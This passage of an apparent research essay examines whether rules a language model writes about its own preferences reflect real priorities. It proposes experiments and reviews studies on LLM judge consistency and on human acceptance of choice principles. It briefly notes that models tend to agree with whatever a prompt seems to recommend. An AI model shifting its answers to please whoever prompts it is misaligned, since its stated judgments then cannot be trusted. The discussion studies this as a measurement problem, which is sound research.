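The most obvious test is to delete the rule, but the result is easy to misread because writing a rule doesn't change the model's weights. Once the system deletes the text and clears the conversation, the model's choices must return to their old pattern. The informative figure is how often those choices matched the rule before it was written. Suppose the model's choices between pairs of jobs match the rule 98% of the time with the text in view. If they already matched 90% of the time before the model wrote the rule, most of the consistency was the model's own, but if they matched only 55% of the time, the text produced nearly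 all of it.

Either figure is compatible with the notebook view, since Otto also can't find the museum without his notebook. Deleting the rule but leaving the earlier choices in the conversation would not help settle the question, because the model could copy the visible pattern.

On all three views, rewording the rule without changing its meaning should leave the choices unchanged. Nearly every judge failed this test when the score scale was reversed. A model that passes is responding to the meaning of its rule, but the loan officer does that too, so passing can't show whose priorities the rule expresses.

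Cases that the rule does not cover are more revealing. Suppose a model's rule ranks jobs by security, then pay, then interest, and the model has to choose between two jobs that tie on all three but differ in commuting time. If such choices are no more consistent than those of a model without a rule, the rule has produced only surface conformity. Researchers can also test whether the stated priority extends to other subjects. They might expect a model that puts security above pay to prefer a fixed-rate mortgage to a variable one that is probably cheaper. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence against a general priority, because a person can be cautious about jobs and still take risks with money.

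A chain of trades tests whether the rule controls a sequence of actions as well as separate answers. Suppose the rule ranks job A above B and B above C, and the model starts with C. Someone offers it B, then A, then C again, each for a small fee, which could be some of a limited number of steps that the model needs for another task. The model should accept the first two trades and refuse the third. A model with cyclic choices would accept all three and end up with C again, having lost three fees. A model that refused every trade would lose no fees but would still break the rule by keeping C, so researchers should look at which trades a model accepts as well as what it loses.

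Removing the rule partway through the chain would distinguish the three views, whereas passing this test does not. If the model then pays to take back a job that it has just paid to leave, its earlier resistance depended on the written rule. Under the persistence view, that would count against the model, while under the notebook view it would count as damage to the agent.

The fifth test is to substitute an opposite rule. One copy of the model gets the ranking it wrote, a second gets that ranking reversed, and a third gets a random one. If all three follow their rankings equally well, their choices show compliance rather than preference. If the model follows its own ranking 97% of the time and the reverse 80%, something besides the text is affecting its choices. The criteria have to make sense in both directions. A model might resist "Prefer lower pay" because it looks like a typing error.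 Employer size is a better criterion because there are good arguments for both large and small employers.

A model that follows opposite rules equally well may still have preferences of its own. Capable models follow simple, explicit rules almost perfectly, so any difference in obedience would be hard to detect, and the loan officer also follows both of the bank's tables. Cases that the rules leave open are more informative. If copies of the model with opposite rules decide these cases the same way, that shared tendency is more likely to be the model's own priority than anything in either rule.

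### Rankings that do not act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model does better work when the reward is something it ranks highly, which would be another sign of preference. On the behavioural view, their seven models had clear preferences, because rankings fitted to some of their choices between outcomes predicted nearly all of the rest. The models then wrote competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told them in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won.

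For each comparison, the researchers took one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, such as saving 1,000 people, and one from the bottom third, such as saving a single person. Three judge models then compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons a tie. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the rest (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A larger gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking made no reliable difference. The result was similar on the essay task when the models could reason first.

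The models could write better, and the judges could tell when they did, as the researchers found by changing other parts of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The instruction to make an effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also measurably changed the texts, such as by making incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome made them less than 2 words longer. Entries written for high-ranked outcomes were no better than ordinary entries, and the effort instruction easily improved on those, so the models weren't already doing their best for every outcome.

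Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence of desires that motivate a model elsewhere. That fits the persistence view, but the experiment tested only one way a preference could matter. A conscientious translator can care which charity gets the prize and still do equally good work whichever one it is. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

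The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised consequence can affect the quality of a model's work, so the models did not simply ignore the sponsor. But the models' developers had probably trained them to avoid the outcomes the researchers chose. The models may have been following a learned rule against helping with harm rather than weighing the outcome as they did in the pairwise choices.

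The researchers also suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. This is true of preferences that affect only the answers to a questionnaire. But a model that allocates grants or hospital beds acts on its ranking whenever it chooses, so the ranking can do harm without the model having any extra motivation.

The same design would work for a written rule. A model would write its rule for ranking outcomes, keep it in view, and then write essays for outcomes that the rule ranks high or low. If the quality of the essays doesn't differ between the two, the rule governs the model's choices but not its effort. The prompt should not tell the model to pursue the outcomes in its rule, since that would be another instruction to make an effort.

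### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge model that always chooses the longer answer meets every condition for consistent choice between answers of different lengths. Each answer has a fixed word count, and choosing by a fixed score can't produce cycles, whatever the score measures. The judge will also always choose a long wrong answer over a short right one.

On the behavioural view, this judge is coherent and its utility function is the word count. Coherence isn't meant to guarantee good values, so a rise in consistency doesn't show that a rule has made a judge more accurate. Two experiments measured consistency and agreement with people separately, and found that higher consistency didn't always come with higher agreement.

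In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to improve rubrics by finding the parts that judge models read differently. Their panel had three Claude models and two small models from OpenAI and Google. Each judge applied every clause of a rubric to a set of sample texts, and Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, rewrote the clauses on which the panel disagreed most. The rewriting model saw no human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses that the researchers picked at random from the rest.

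On SummEval, the set of news summaries, the panel's agreement rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the randomly chosen clauses left it at 0.572, so the gain depended on which clauses the model rewrote. But the correlation between the panel's scores and expert ratings did not detectably change (0.501 before, 0.494 after). The control rubric, which hadn't raised agreement, had the highest correlation with the experts, at 0.516, although the difference could be due to chance.

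The rewritten rubrics did not reliably improve either kind of agreement for medical conversations or chatbot dialogues. This may be partly because the researchers rewrote only five of the medical set's 34 criteria.

Han and Kim's explanation is that a model can detect that a clause is ambiguous but not which reading the human raters intended. It may rewrite the clause to fit the wrong reading, and the judges will then agree on that reading. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human ratings or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean.

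Clearer wording did not make every judge more consistent from run to run. The share of pairs of runs that gave the same summary different scores fell from 10% to 5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but rose from 9% to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A model that clarifies its own rule could run into the same problem. If it revises "prefer meaningful work" to "prefer jobs that help many people", its later choices will probably be more consistent. But the model may have picked that reading only because it was easy to state. The best available check on the revised rule is to compare it with the choices the model made before the rule existed, just as a judge's ratings can be compared with human ratings.

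Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured a simpler kind of consistency. Two small open-weight judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, used a rubric to score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. The answers all came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and nine people also scored them.

LLaMA gave an answer exactly the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, and Qwen did so in 92.3%. But the correlation between the judges' scores and the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain these low correlations, because the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967. LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's but less accurate. They were 23 points too high on average, compared with about 10 for Qwen, and in mathematics they were almost unrelated to the human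 scores.

Answer length explained little of the disagreement, so these judges weren't simply following the longer-answer rule. They are old and small, and current models would probably be more accurate. But any model, accurate or not, that always outputs its most likely score will give the same answer the same score every time, however bad that score is.

Researchers are even more tempted to judge success by consistency when a model makes its own choices and there are no human ratings to compare them with, because consistency is often the only thing they can measure.

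### Principles that people accept and break

People also accept rules they don't follow, and experimenters have asked them what they make of the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six principles of choice, including transitivity. The choices were between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each principle, participants decided whether to have it applied to their choices automatically. A participant who accepted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C would then get A rather than C, while one who declined it would choose between A and C herself. Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned.

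Of the participants, 83% accepted transitivity. Only 11% accepted its opposite, under which choosing A over B and B over C leads to choosing C over A, so most people weren't just agreeing to whatever the researchers proposed. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that had led people to violate the principles in earlier experiments. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43% violated it. Across all six principles, people who had accepted a principle broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had declined it. This difference could be due to chance.

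Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed each participant the accepted principle next to the choices that broke it. The participant could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or do neither. People changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of the conflicts, dropped the principle in 13% and left both unchanged in 37%.

Savage once had the same experience with his own choices. In the passage Nielsen and Rehbeck use as their epigraph, he says he had "corrected an error" by reversing his preference.

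An older experiment found more resistance. In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used problems in which many people break one of Savage's principles, that a result shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Participants read arguments for and against the principle, then chose again. Most of those who had broken it broke it again.

The two experiments don't contradict each other. Slovic and Tversky's participants had not accepted the principle beforehand, and they read a case against it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also point out that the earlier studies lacked some features of their own experiment, such as payment for the decisions or a choice about the principle in general. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments like Nielsen and Rehbeck's involve some "education" or "preaching". Some participants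 may have changed their choices because the principle seemed official.

These results favour the milder version of the persistence view. Accepting a principle affected what people regarded as a mistake, even though it didn't make them obey the principle. A strict test that measured only whether choices fitted the principle would have missed this effect.

A matching experiment on a language model would have four steps:

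1. In separate conversations, ask the model whether it wants transitivity, or its opposite, to decide some of its choices.
2. Collect choices between many pairs of options in new conversations, in both orders.
3. Show the model each conflict between an accepted principle and its choices, and let it change either one or neither.
4. Give it new options in a fresh conversation, with its revised principle but without its earlier choices.

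The opposite principle matters even more with language models than it did with people, because models often agree with whatever a prompt seems to recommend. If the model revises its choices just as readily to fit the opposite principle, the revisions show compliance. The fourth step tests whether the revision affects anything beyond the choices the researchers pointed out. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* covered part of the third step by asking a model whether it wanted to remove the cycles in its choices.

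### Choosing to follow a rule

Halevy and Mayraz tested whether people would rather follow a rule than decide each case separately. In 30 problems, 324 students and online workers divided a budget among shares in two, three or six companies. Share prices varied, and only shares in one randomly chosen company paid out. Participants set each allocation themselves in ten problems and designed one rule for a computer to apply in another ten. They then chose which method to use for the last ten.

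Two-thirds of the participants chose the rule (79% of the online workers and 49% of the students). The rules allowed fewer allocations than deciding by hand, so someone with a definite ranking of all the allocations would almost certainly have done better without a rule.

Saving effort doesn't seem to explain the preference. The share of participants whose choices by hand fitted some ranking fell from 78% with two companies to 50% with six, so the problems evidently became harder. But the share who chose the rule hardly changed, at 68% and 70%. Halevy and Mayraz think many of these people had no detailed ranking to express and made up for it by adopting a reasonable rule. If so, the rule didn't describe preferences they already had, and a language model that writes a rule may be doing something similar.

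Of the people who chose to use a rule, 72% picked one that no simple utility function can reproduce. A few of the available rules produced contradictory choices. Halevy and Mayraz give an example with three companies and a budget of 450. The rule is to buy equal numbers of shares in every company whose share price is at most twice the lowest.

| Share prices | Shares bought | Cost of the other row's shares at these prices |
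| --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 12, 14 | 25, 25, 0 | 436 |
| 8, 9, 16 | 13.6, 13.6, 13.6 | 425 |

In each row, the investor could have bought the other row's shares and had money left over. She therefore chooses each set of shares over the other, depending on the prices. No ranking fits both choices if more shares are better than fewer. A threshold causes the inconsistency, as it did with the headphones. Someone who designs a rule, prefers it to deciding by hand and follows it perfectly can still be incoherent on the behavioural view.

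People were more likely to use the rule they had designed if it agreed with the choices they had made by hand. This suggests that many of them picked it because it matched how they already chose. In a related experiment, Antler and Arad had people commit in advance to the total gain or loss at which they would stop playing a series of lotteries. Most participants' behaviour was inconsistent with prominent theories of risky choice, so rules that people adopt willingly often don't fit the standard models of preference.

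Researchers could run a similar test by having a model choose freely between 20 pairs of jobs, write a rule and apply it to another 20, then pick either method for the last 20. They should also sometimes offer the model a rule that another model wrote. If it accepts that rule as often as its own, it may like having a rule or think that the user wants one, but it shows no attachment to the one it wrote. The model should not see its earlier choices when it decides, because it could then check which rule fits them better.

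### Replacing a judge with a formula

Following a rule can also make a judge more accurate. In "Man versus Model of Man" (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones from only 861 patients' scores on a standard personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores that imitated the clinician's judgments as closely as possible. On average, these formulas predicted the actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with a correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28.

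The formulas used no information that the clinicians lacked. They were better because they applied the same weights to every patient, while a clinician might be tired, distracted or influenced by the previous case. If a judge has sensible priorities but applies them inconsistently, a rule can remove some of the errors and keep the priorities. This is the best evidence from humans for writing down one's own rule.

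Robyn Dawes, in "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), showed that the clinicians' weights contributed very little. On the same patients, formulas with random weights of the correct sign had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses. Equal weights did better, at 0.34. The important steps were choosing the relevant scores, knowing the correct sign for each one's weight, and combining them the same way every time.

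Language models may differ in this respect, since equal weights made Sun and colleagues' learned rubrics much less accurate. Those criteria came from a large model-generated bank, and a weak criterion in such a list can greatly reduce accuracy if it counts as much as a good one. Clinicians' test scores, by contrast, had already been through decades of selection.

Freedman and Toni's formulas are built like Goldberg's, since they imitate a model's own choices. But their drug, policy and software problems had no correct answers, so nobody can say whether the formulas chose better than the models. A proper test needs a task with known outcomes, such as predicting which loans borrowers repaid. Researchers would compare the model's own verdicts with four formulas that use the same criteria:

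- weights fitted to the model's past verdicts
- weights that the model wrote down itself
- equal weights
- random weights with the right signs

If the fitted weights are more accurate than the model's own verdicts, applying its priorities consistently makes the model more accurate. If the weights it wrote down do no better than random ones, its written rule is useful for the list of criteria, and the stated trade-offs add only consistency.
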